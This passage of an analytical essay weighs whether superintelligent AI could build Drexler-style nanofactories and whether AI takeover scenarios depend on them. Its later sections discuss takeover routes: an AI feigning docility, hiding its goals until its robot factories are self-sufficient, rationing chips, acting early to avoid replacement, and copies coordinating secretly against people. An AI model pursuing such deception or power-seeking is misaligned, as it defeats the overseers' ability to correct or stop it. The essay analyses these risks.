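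Yudkowsky and Soares also give historical examples. Astronomers first tested Einstein's general theory of relativity on new data in 1919, more than three years after he completed it. Careful thinkers could tell before then that it was right, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Engineers can't easily repair a space probe, so they think much harder before launch than programmers do before releasing software. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years.

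These examples show that thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, but nanotechnology differs from each. Einstein had to find a new theory, whereas physicists have known the basic theory of chemistry since the 1920s. Nanotechnology instead requires computing that theory's consequences and observing what is on particular surfaces. Space probes use parts that engineers have already tested on Earth. The genome project still took 13 years, partly because researchers had to develop the better equipment first.

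Another suggestion is to skip a test by building a device that works whichever way the test would have turned out. The first GPS satellites carried two clock settings, one that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not. A nanofactory could similarly carry two different tools for each doubtful reaction. It would then have to detect which tool worked, which is itself an experiment, though a quick and automatic one. This approach only helps with problems that the designer has foreseen.

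### Starting with proteins

Yudkowsky and Soares outline a route that begins with proteins, as Drexler's did in 1981. Ribosomes in living cells would make newly designed proteins. Some of these proteins would move or join molecules other than amino acids, as some natural enzymes do. The products would be smaller and more precise tools, which would build machines from stronger materials.

AI has already done well at the first stage. Protein folding once looked hopeless for computers, because the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with the length of the chain. AI programs avoided most of that calculation by learning from a public databank, which now holds hundreds of thousands of structures that experimenters have worked out. Protein designers such as David Baker's group have since produced new enzymes whose structures closely match their designs. This is good evidence that AI can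 find shortcuts through problems that look intractable. But such shortcuts may depend on a lot of laboratory work, as this one did, and no similar databank exists for the later stages.

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a review of diamond mechanosynthesis, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal doubts that starting with proteins would solve the chemical problems of the later stages. Two reactive tools can fuse whether a protein or a microscope is holding them, and a floppy protein arm would hold a tool less steadily than a microscope does. Passing through several materials of increasing stiffness could make each step smaller, but every extra material would need its own tools and reactions, which would also have to be tested.

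### How far can simulation go?

Quantum mechanics can in principle predict any chemical reaction, but exact calculations are far too slow for anything except the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations. The more accurate methods become more expensive very quickly as the system grows. For one highly accurate kind, the work is proportional to the seventh power of the system's size, *n*:

work ∝ *n*<sup>7</sup>

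If such a calculation takes an hour for 10 atoms, it would take 10<sup>7</sup> hours, or more than 1,100 years, for 100 atoms. A computer a million times faster could handle only about seven times as many atoms in the same time. Density functional theory is a faster and very widely used method whose computing time typically grows with the third power of the number of atoms. If it also took an hour for 10 atoms, it would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, for 100, and a computer a million times faster could handle 100 times as many atoms in the same time. A better method therefore helps much more than a bigger computer.

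In an online discussion of titotal's work, the head of a molecular nanotechnology company said that existing programs are far too imprecise to plan diamondoid reactions. The methods that are practical to run often have errors larger than the energy differences that decide which reaction happens. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted odds between two outcomes about fiftyfold. The company head also said that some of the reactions Freitas and Merkle had simulated for their set of diamond-building tools went differently in the laboratory, and expected that even a superintelligence would need years of experiments.

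Some of this pessimism went too far. Chemists regularly use a seventh-power method on molecules with a few dozen atoms, although the company head thought no such method could handle anything larger than helium. Researchers also don't need to model a whole machine this way. They can apply quantum mechanics to the atoms that react and simpler rules to those that merely hold them in place. Cowie and colleagues did this for CBN Nano's carbon transfers, and the simulations agreed with the structures they saw. But they could check theory against experiment as they worked, an advantage that anyone working from theory alone would lack.

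These simulations are also slow, because they advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. A reaction that lasts a picosecond takes 1,000 steps, or 17 minutes if the computer needs one second for each. Drexler's machines would place a molecule every microsecond, and simulating that microsecond at the same rate would take about 32 years. Nobody could find an error that happens once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts by running such a simulation repeatedly. The designer would have to estimate the error's frequency from calculated energies, and small mistakes in those energies would change the estimate greatly.

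Machine learning can make simulation much faster. A program trained on many accurate calculations can learn to predict such results with far less computation. The company head was impressed by one such program that was trained on crystals but also worked well for liquids and gases. This suggests that learned models can be useful outside the systems they were trained on, but it doesn't show that they can be trusted on bare, highly reactive surfaces, where few measurements exist to check them.

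A critic in the same discussion replied that a superintelligence might notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, prove new mathematical simplifications, or look for areas of chemistry that are easier to predict. The last idea is the most promising because a designer of tools, like Drexler's protein engineer, needs only some cases to be predictable. An error rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> requires an energy margin of about 0.9 electronvolts. If the calculations might be wrong by 0.3 electronvolts, the designer can use only reactions with a calculated margin of at least 1.2. Fewer reactions will qualify, but the inaccuracy matters little for those that do.

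A reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a copy of titotal's article with its own comments, imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and almost no experiments. The reader guessed they would have a 40 percent chance of developing the technology. The company head answered that they would have no chance, and compared them to people trying to deduce how many fingers a person is holding up behind his back.

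The comparison is fair for facts that can't be inferred from what the thinkers already know, such as the arrangement of atoms at the end of a particular microscope tip, but not for chemistry in general, because known laws determine how molecules react. A billion years of thought could probably produce a good list of candidate designs, but it is much less certain that the first one built would work.

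### Kokotajlo and titotal

In an exchange in the comments on titotal's article in September and October 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, objected that titotal had mostly asked how soon human scientists could build a nanofactory. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
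| Is a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Is something self-copying and more impressive than natural life possible, in any material? | 95% | Above 95% |
| Would a million superintelligences build something like a powerful nanofactory in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |
| Would it be diamondoid? | About 5% | No figure given |

Kokotajlo's 5 percent and titotal's "0 to 10%" are similar answers to different questions. Kokotajlo thought diamondoid machines were probably possible, but expected a superintelligence to choose something easier, because the best possible material might take hundreds or thousands of times more work than one that was good enough. titotal doubted that diamondoid factories could work at all, because a single impossible step would be enough to stop them. They nearly agreed that machines better than bacteria were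 possible, but titotal had no idea how much better. A machine slightly better than a bacterium might be far less capable than a nanofactory.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50 percent estimate, and thought titotal's numbers were no better founded. He argued, reasonably, that past failure shows only that the technology needs more insight, computation and experiments than people have supplied so far. It might need twice as much or a million times as much, so a forecaster should spread the probability over that whole range.

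Suppose developing molecular nanotechnology takes somewhere between one and a million times as much research as people have already done, with each factor of ten equally likely. An AI that could supply a thousand times as much would have a 50 percent chance of success, and one that could supply only ten times as much would have about a 17 percent chance. A million superintelligences could easily supply a thousand times as much thought. It is much less obvious that they could run a thousand times as many experiments in a few years, so the estimate depends on whether thought or experiments limit progress.

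Kokotajlo was unsure whether computation or experimental data would run out first. titotal expected experiments to be the limit, and argued that an AI employing people in a laboratory would have to work at their pace. If it wanted to do without them, people would first have to build it an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people could act as the AI's hands without needing to stop and think, and that a million superintelligences with a country's cooperation could build an automated laboratory in a year or two.

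Part of this disagreement was about politics. titotal imagined an AI that had to work in secret, which would greatly limit its equipment and staff. Kokotajlo had not assumed secrecy, but agreed it would make the project significantly harder. titotal also doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate, or that everyone in a country of helpers would keep quiet. These are good objections to a secret project, but they hardly apply to one that a government openly supports.

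### What can AI already do?

By August 2026, an AI had solved a mathematical problem that had defeated experts for 80 years, so insight may become plentiful even before superintelligence arrives. But mathematics requires no samples or vacuum pumps, and a computer can often check a finished proof, so this success is weak evidence of how fast AI could do laboratory work.

Experiments with STMs are a better test, because mechanosynthesis depends on them. Researchers have automated several parts of the work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) is about building patterns on a surface automatically. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) is about interpreting STM images. It cites a self-driving laboratory that makes molecules on surfaces in an ultra-high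 vacuum, and a 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues on an AI system that carries out reactions at single chosen bonds in molecules lying on gold. This work helps with finding and repeating reactions, but none of it builds a three-dimensional object.

Preparing the tip is one of the most tedious jobs, as Moriarty's group found on diamond. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, gave this job to general-purpose AI models. A human expert first taught an AI agent how to reshape a tip by tapping it on the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. The researchers then deliberately spoiled a tip and left the agent to fix it without help. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 71 minutes. Claude Opus 5 took 116 minutes with another tip, even though the motor that moved the microscope had jammed. A human expert checked the final images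 and accepted both.

During the second run, the agent applied the same voltage pulse twice. The first pulse turned the end of the tip into a cluster of points, and the second sharpened it. Nobody could have predicted this from the instrument's readings, because they didn't show where the tip's last few atoms were. The agent succeeded as people do, by looking at the result and trying again.

Other trials went less well. When the motor first jammed, nobody told the agent, and it guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue. It ordered longer moves, but 6,000 motor steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. In another trial, the researchers bent a tip on purpose without telling the agent. The agent correctly reported that something was wrong but never worked out what. The human operator couldn't get a good picture with the bent tip either, and Cheng and colleagues note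 that the available measurements may not have been enough to identify the fault.

One agent worked for 222 minutes without finding a clean patch of crystal, and finally suggested replacing the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the software could not do, and the agent then finished in 29 minutes. A smarter agent might have asked for this, but a person or machine would still have had to turn the holder.

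In 2023 titotal joked that no AI could work out that a careless colleague was contaminating the samples. The new agents can notice that an experiment has gone wrong, and sometimes recover, but they still struggle when the cause is something nobody has told them about. More capable models have since replaced both models that succeeded, so some of these failures may not last. A superintelligence would probably diagnose faults much better, and it could ask for more sensors and robot hands, but the microscope would still need time to scan and the tip would still behave unpredictably.

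### What if only the thinking gets faster?

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one spent choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

The same arithmetic applies to research. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

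1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

The table applies this to a project of 60 years, titotal's minimum for nanofactories at the 2023 pace of research.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 years | 30 years |
| 90% | 11 years | 6 years |
| 99% | 6.5 years | 8 months |

If half the project is laboratory work, making thought a thousand times faster instead of ten times faster saves only three more years. A superintelligence could finish within a year only if the project were almost entirely thought, or if it could shorten the laboratory work as well.

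One such way is to choose better experiments. If an AI could learn twice as much from each hour in the laboratory, 30 years of experiments would shrink to 15. Ten laboratories working in parallel could do that work in 18 months if no experiment depended on the result of another. If half of the experiments had to be done one after another, the work would still take about eight years, and more laboratories would help very little.

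A sceptic could make a similar argument about AI research, which depends on experiments that use scarce computer chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers this objection and concludes that there is a good chance the shortage of chips would not slow AI's self-improvement until a late stage. That conclusion doesn't automatically apply to chemistry, because AI researchers can often test an idea on a smaller model and make the software more efficient, while a chemist who wants to know how a surface behaves must usually prepare the surface.

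Testing for rare errors is easier to speed up than discovering new reactions, because the trials don't depend on each other. The three million trials needed to show that a reaction fails less than once in a million attempts would take one microscope almost six years, but a thousand microscopes could do them in about two days. Building and maintaining that many microscopes is a matter of money and industrial capacity.

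Experiments often have to be done in order, because one result determines what to try next. Suppose the project needs 500 rounds of experiments, each depending on the last. They would take almost ten years at a week per round, 16 months at a day per round, and three weeks at an hour per round. Nobody knows how many rounds a nanofactory would need, but insight can shorten each one. With CBN Nano's inverted microscope, for example, operators can move to the next molecule after a failed reaction instead of repairing a metal tip.

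## Does the case for AI takeover depend on nanotechnology?

If a superintelligence needed many years to develop molecular nanotechnology, it might still take over by other means. Nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's usual example for years, but he now says the argument works without it. He is probably right about takeover in general, but a takeover within days and without warning would need some technology about as fast as the one Drexler described.

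An AI that wanted to get rid of people would have to defeat anyone who tried to stop it and then keep itself running. People currently provide the electricity, repairs and new chips that data centres need. Nanofactories could solve both problems within days, because they could make weapons as well as power stations and computers. Most of the alternatives solve only one of the problems or take much longer.

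### From "rapid infrastructure" to "diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that a very fast mind would first want "rapid infrastructure", meaning some way to change the physical world on a large scale without waiting for people. To an AI that thought a million times faster than a person, a week would seem like about 19,000 years. Molecular nanotechnology suited such a mind because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of precise parts. Yudkowsky imagined an AI developing it from proteins in about a week, but he presented this as just one story he had thought of. He also wrote of nanotechnology "or other rapid infrastructure", so even in 2008 his argument depended more on speed than on Drexler's machines.

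The chapter also recommends that designers of a safe AI assume it will have absolute power, because a design that would hurt people if the AI had magic is a bad design anyway. This is a sensible safety margin, like building a bridge for heavier lorries than any now on the road, but it is not evidence that an AI would get such power.

*Cognitive Superpowers*, a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), gives nanotechnology a smaller role. It lists six "superpowers" an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has a superpower only if it is much better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined. Nanotechnology is one possible product of the technology research superpower.

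In Bostrom's scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be docile, and acts openly once it no longer needs secrecy. It might then use nanotechnology as a weapon, or to cover the Earth's surface with power stations and computers within days or weeks, which would kill people by destroying their habitat. But Bostrom also describes an AI that gains power through politics, financial markets or existing weapons, without inventing anything, though he thinks these routes may be "unnecessarily slow". He warns readers not to fixate on the details of any scenario, since nobody can know them in advance.

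In the same chapter, Bostrom argues that a patient, united civilisation with only today's technology could eventually settle much of the universe if it faced no intelligent opposition. It could postpone nanotechnology until it had become wiser. If so, an AI without opponents wouldn't need nanotechnology either. Fast manufacturing is valuable to an AI mainly because people, or other AIs, might otherwise stop it before it finished.

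Yudkowsky's best-known version of the argument is *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He first published it in June 2022 as a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the second item, he claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with a modest connection to the outside world could easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". He usually gives nanotechnology as the example because he thinks Drexler's calculations set a safe lower limit on what is possible. In this example, an AI gets someone to mix proteins that form a crude first factory, which leads to "diamondoid bacteria". These would run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air and spread around the world before anyone noticed.

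Yudkowsky seems to have coined "diamondoid bacteria" in 2021. The phrase has no established scientific meaning, and the machines would not be biological bacteria. It made his example memorable but easy to ridicule, and at least one prominent critic has cited it as a reason to dismiss the danger from AI altogether. *For FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about how casually people there discussed molecular nanotechnology, saying that skipping over the physics "sets off every crackpot alarm I have".

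*AGI Ruin* also describes nanotechnology as a possible way to prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky argues that whoever first builds a controllable AGI must quickly use it to prevent everyone else from building an uncontrollable one. His example is an AI whose nanomachines destroy every graphics chip in the world. He doesn't recommend this but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. Any AI that could do it could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to get its goals right on their first serious attempt.

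If nanotechnology is much harder than Yudkowsky thinks, people may get more practice with weaker AI systems before any system can build it. That practice would help only if the weaker systems had no other way to take over, and MIRI's list of dangerous abilities also includes manipulating people and hacking enough computers to build a smarter successor.

Yudkowsky and Soares left nanotechnology out of the main scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the accompanying website, If Anyone Builds It, they say they deliberately chose a takeover in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom, and that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument. One commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* was glad that Yudkowsky had dropped his focus on exotic nanotechnology. But he and Soares still expect a superintelligence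 to find some technology at least as powerful, and they think that with the hourly doubling Drexler described, a lead of only a few months could be enough to destroy every competitor.

### Does it matter if the example fails?

In an online discussion of diamondoid bacteria, one reader compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who keeps warning that exploding boilers will sink the ship. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The reader said the passenger might still be right but should be a little less confident. Another reader replied that the real theory was sabotage, and that exploding the boilers was only one way a saboteur might sink the ship.

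How much the case for AI takeover weakens without nanotechnology depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose someone gives nanotechnology a 50 percent chance of making an AI independent of people, engineered organisms also 50 percent, and robot factories 90 percent. If the three are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 97.5 percent. Ruling out nanotechnology lowers it only to 95 percent.

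A takeover within weeks depends more on nanotechnology, because robot factories would be too slow. Ruling out nanotechnology cuts the chance of such a takeover from 75 percent to 50 percent. The drop could be larger, because whatever stops an AI from designing nanotechnology might also stop it from designing new organisms.

### Could an AI do without people?

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argues that an AI could not safely kill everyone first and build its own industry later. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world profoundly.) Power stations break down without people to repair them. The chips used for AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers, who learned it through years of practice.

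Robots with hands as good as human ones would still have to learn these skills, and the AI couldn't be sure they had succeeded without testing the robots. The article argues that people would be much more likely to notice an AI practising chip-making or running its own power grid than one lying about its goals.

A commenter objected that the article doesn't approach the problem from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious ways to make it easier. For example, the AI could ration its chips. If it ran a tenth of them at a time and kept the rest as spares, a six-year supply might last about 60 years, provided the stored chips didn't deteriorate. The AI would think more slowly, but it would have decades to rebuild the chip industry. Electricity would be more urgent, because the grid would start to fail long before the chips did. The AI would therefore need its own generators, and machines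 able to repair them, before it acted.

An AI could also leave people alive and in their jobs. AI Impacts considers an AI that enslaves or persuades the necessary workers, but thinks this would be hard because the workers are spread over so many countries. That may overstate the difficulty. Chip engineers already work for companies whose owners they have never met, and an AI that controlled those companies, or their governments, might not have to persuade them of anything new. The claim that an AI needs its own industry therefore applies to one that wants to eliminate people or make itself safe from them, since an AI content to rule through people could put off building that industry.

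Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI might defeat humanity without exotic technology or even superintelligence. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If the copies worked together against people, they could earn money, recruit human allies and break into computer systems until they controlled well-defended sites with their own equipment. This argument makes far weaker assumptions about technology than Yudkowsky's example, but stronger ones about behaviour, because the copies must share a goal and coordinate without people finding out.

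### Engineered organisms

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* begins its case for substitutes by supposing that Drexler's critics are correct and that nothing can beat biology at the molecular scale. Biology can still produce creatures that build large machines, since it produced people. The paper suggests designing a species that lives in colonies, as ants do, and builds nuclear power stations and chip factories by instinct. Its DNA could easily hold the plans, because a gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes (215 million gigabytes).

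Storing the plans would be easier than carrying them out. The organisms would have to find materials, correct mistakes and work as precisely as a chip factory. Humans, the only animals that build power stations today, take nearly two decades to grow up and learn how to build them from other people.

A commenter on the essay avoided some of this difficulty by proposing "biorobots", organisms that would leave the thinking to an AI controlling them by radio. They would perhaps be as small as insects and multiply as quickly. Another commenter, citing Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, answered that flies would have to merge into larger bodies without overheating, or become far more sophisticated than any real fly. Radio control would help with sophistication but not with size. A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, so it would take about 70 million to match the weight of a person.

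Engineered organisms would work in conditions that suit biology, as Jones recommends, and AI has already made protein design much easier. But one commenter points out that they offer no obvious way to make computer chips. An AI seeking independence might use them for labour, materials or fuel, and would still need something much like an ordinary factory to make its chips.

### Robot factories

The other substitute in the essay is a robot factory that can build a complete copy of itself. The essay treats this as obviously possible, and it is hard to disagree. The world economy already reproduces all its own machinery, so robots that could do every human job could do the same. The dispute is about how quickly they could do it. The essay takes its doubling time of five weeks from Carl Feynman, who has written about self-copying machines.

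Five weeks is very fast by today's industrial standards. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that this number was doubling every six months, though from a tiny base. The robotic arm industry, which is mature and makes about 570,000 arms a year, was doubling its production only every eight years. Emergencies such as the Second World War typically multiplied an industry's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A new factory takes at best six to nine months to build in China, and usually more than two years in Western countries.

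These construction times don't rule out a five-week doubling time, because each factory could equip many others at once. But if every new factory took six months to build, each existing one would have to supply the machinery for about 36 more in that time. Designing factories much smaller and simpler than today's would be a more plausible way to reach five weeks. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run everything and that robots don't build robots, so their figures probably understate what a superintelligence could do.

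The best objection to the five-week figure comes from a discussion of machine shops in the comments on the essay. A machine shop can make most of the parts of another machine shop, but its owners almost always buy their tools instead, because the economy can turn raw materials into tools far faster than one shop can. The commenter who made this point also gave the five-year estimate for an isolated shop, and asked why anyone should expect to go straight from no self-copying machines to ones that outgrow the whole economy. A long period in which machines make most of their parts and the rest are bought seems more likely.

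A defender suggested that every fourth shop could make something else, such as mining or forestry robots, to supply the missing inputs. If diverting a quarter of the output were enough, the doubling time would rise only from five weeks to just under seven, and a millionfold increase would take about two and a half years instead of just under two. The other commenter expected a much longer delay because mining and forestry machines have so many parts.

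If factories that copy themselves can't make even one of the parts they need, their growth can be much slower than exponential. Humanoid robots need reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière calculate that existing production of two kinds of reducer could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought them all. A factory that made every other part could not exceed that limit, however often it copied itself. Reducers are fairly easy to make, and a surge in demand might raise their production ten- to thirtyfold by 2030. Advanced chips are much harder to make, and a self-sufficient robot industry would need both.

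Robot factories are still possible despite the machine-shop objection, because an AI could copy a whole economy's worth of industries instead of a single shop. But the smallest self-sufficient system might include mines, refineries, chemical works and chip factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as the technology improves.

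In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would set. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then run factories that copy themselves without people, and only later develop atomically precise manufacturing. If they are right about the order, AI would stop needing people before it had nanotechnology.

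### What slower growth would change

Suppose a self-copying system has to grow a millionfold, which takes about 20 doublings, before it can support an AI without human help. If nobody notices it until it has grown a thousandfold, people have about ten doublings left in which to respond.

| System | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold | Time left once people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanofactories, at Drexler's speed | 1 hour | 20 hours | 10 hours |
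| Robot factories, in the essay | 5 weeks | just under 2 years | about 1 year |
| Automated industry with today's technology | 1 year | 20 years | 10 years |
| Isolated machine shop | 5 years | 100 years | 50 years |

In ten hours, governments would hardly have time to agree on what was happening, but in a year they could inspect factories, cut off electricity and stop deliveries of essential parts. The AI could give them less time by starting with more self-copying factories. The essay suggests making the first ones in secret or in ordinary factories. Starting with a thousand instead of one would save about ten doublings, or nearly a year if each takes five weeks.

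Robot factories would also be much harder to hide than microscopic machines, since they need land, materials and large amounts of power. But people may still welcome them. A commenter on the essay expects that an AI which needed a robotic supply chain would seem extremely well behaved and would tell investors and governments how rich the factories could make them. People would discover its real goals only once the factories could run entirely without human help. Slow growth would then give people time to respond but no obvious reason to do so, especially if each country feared that another would build the factories first.

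Until then, the AI would depend on people, and its makers could retrain it or switch it off if they discovered a problem. The same commenter thinks people might get "two or three shots" at making an AI safe if it were only slightly superhuman and had nothing better than robot factories. *AGI Ruin* argues that people get only one. Extra attempts would help only if people could see that the earlier ones had failed, and an AI waiting for its factories would have a strong reason to hide those failures.

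Waiting would also be risky for the AI. It might need two years or more to build an industry, and in that time its makers could replace it with a newer model that had different goals. It might therefore act early, with a poor chance of success, which could give people a warning they would otherwise not get. Or it might try to secure its position through politics or hacking while the factories were being built.

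Even a doubling time of one year could change the balance of power quickly, which is why Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a country with a fifth of world output doubled its economy every year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, it would overtake all the others combined in just over two years. From outside, it could be hard to tell whether the country's leaders controlled the AI or the AI controlled them.

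## Would a superintelligence be godlike without it?

An AI that outgrew every rival economy would be extremely powerful, but people who call superintelligence "godlike" usually imagine a mind that can rearrange the physical world as it likes, almost at once, with nobody able to stop it. Whether a superintelligence would be godlike in this sense depends on how far technology can go, how fast the superintelligence would get there, and how large its lead over everyone else would be.

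Molecular nanotechnology raises the answer to all three questions. If Drexler's calculations are right, materials, medicine and computers could become far better than today's. If most of the remaining work is design, a very fast mind could finish it quickly. And if nanofactories can double every hour, a short head start could be decisive.

Imagine two rivals who start with identical factories, one of them six months before the other. By the time the second begins, the first has multiplied its stock by

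2<sup>head start / doubling time</sup>

| What doubles | Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Nanofactories, at Drexler's speed | 1 hour | As large as energy and materials allow |
| Self-copying robot factories | 5 weeks | About 37 times |
| Automated industry with today's technology | 1 year | About 1.4 times |

The three answers can also differ. In his 1959 lecture, Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. According to If Anyone Builds It, a modern two-terabyte memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much data, in a storage element several times as wide. Feynman was right about how far technology could go, but it has not reached that density after more than six decades of rapid progress.

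A large lead doesn't require technology near the limits of physics. A company of modern soldiers with machine guns could have defeated a medieval army. And if everyone acquired nanofactories at the same time, technology could reach those limits without putting anyone far ahead.

### How far could technology go?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have an "utterly overwhelming technological advantage", with machines that surpass cells as aircraft surpass birds. On If Anyone Builds It, they argue that sceptics are often right that a technology is further away than enthusiasts think, but tend to be wrong to say it will never arrive. Many aircraft designs failed, but one success was enough. They apply this argument to concrete goals that physics permits and that an inventor is free to reach by any method.

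This is a good reason to expect technology to go much further, but not by any particular date. Someone in the seventeenth century who expected aircraft would have been right, but badly wrong to expect them within ten years. The argument also holds only if physics permits the goal, which is part of the dispute about diamondoid nanofactories.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They write that ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and that nobody can be certain it could "reshape matter arbitrarily with nanobots", cure ageing, upload brains or build Dyson spheres (vast structures that would capture a star's energy). DeepMind published the report in June 2026 and later revised it to include AI's recent successes in mathematics, but kept this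 warning.

The warning leaves open whether ASI could perform these feats. In *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, published in Faster, Please!, the commentator James Pethokoukis suspects that the researchers mentioned them because they think ASI may well be capable of them. He points out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AI to bring asteroid mining, fusion power and hydrogen fuel from seawater. Hassabis's expectations are weak evidence of what the report's fourteen authors believe, and none of his examples obviously needs molecular nanotechnology.

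The word "arbitrarily" also makes the power they doubt greater than the one Drexler proposed. He said from the beginning that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. A superintelligence might have excellent nanofactories and still be unable to make many arrangements of atoms.

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
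| Real time | Some experiments have to run at the speed of the thing they study |
| Physical manipulation | Some structures are impossible to build, and the rest take time and energy |
| Ignorance | Measurements are imprecise and knowledge is incomplete |
| Complexity | Some calculations take too long on any practical computer |
| Logic | No program can answer every mathematical question |

Some of these limits are so distant that they are hardly a constraint. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one watt could power more than 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures a second. Drexler's rod computer would carry out 10<sup>16</sup> instructions a second on the same power. Even if each instruction erased a hundred bits, a computer at the physical limit would be about 350 times as efficient as his.

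Ignorance is a more immediate limit. Suppose the atoms at the end of a tool could be in any of a thousand equally likely arrangements, and nothing in the AI's existing data favours one of them. However intelligent the AI is, its guess has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. A well-chosen yes-or-no measurement can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten measurements are enough to identify the arrangement. A less intelligent experimenter who tested one arrangement at a time would need about 500 on average. Intelligence can therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but not to zero.

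The same point holds more generally in the theory behind the DeepMind report. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that considers every world a computer program could describe and gives simpler worlds more weight. No real computer could run it, but no other agent would earn more reward on average across all those worlds. Even AIXI starts out uncertain and has to explore and observe before it can act well.

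Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from their six limits whether any particular feat is possible, so the limits don't show whether an ASI could build a nanofactory. They are a sound argument against literal omnipotence, which few people defend, but a being could obey all six and still seem godlike to us.

### How much does extra intelligence help?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't expect it to transform the world within days, but he rejects the idea that it would add little.

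Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, extra intelligence helps less when a project is short of something else. He lists five such constraints: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent complexity, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

His example of inherent complexity is chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. A superintelligence would face the same limit, though it might avoid the problem by working on something more predictable.

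Amodei is cautious even though the AI he imagines is powerful. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years, and to take a tenth of the time or less. Fifty thousand experts would do 500,000 years of work in those ten years. A million of Amodei's geniuses, running at ten times human speed, could do that much thinking in less than three weeks, but he doubts that thinking alone can solve the problem.

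Amodei still expects AI to achieve a great deal. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that with more talented researchers, they could come ten times as often. For example, biologists knew since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If all goes well, Amodei thinks AI could defeat most diseases within five to ten years. That would seem miraculous to many patients, and his argument doesn't depend on Drexler's machines.

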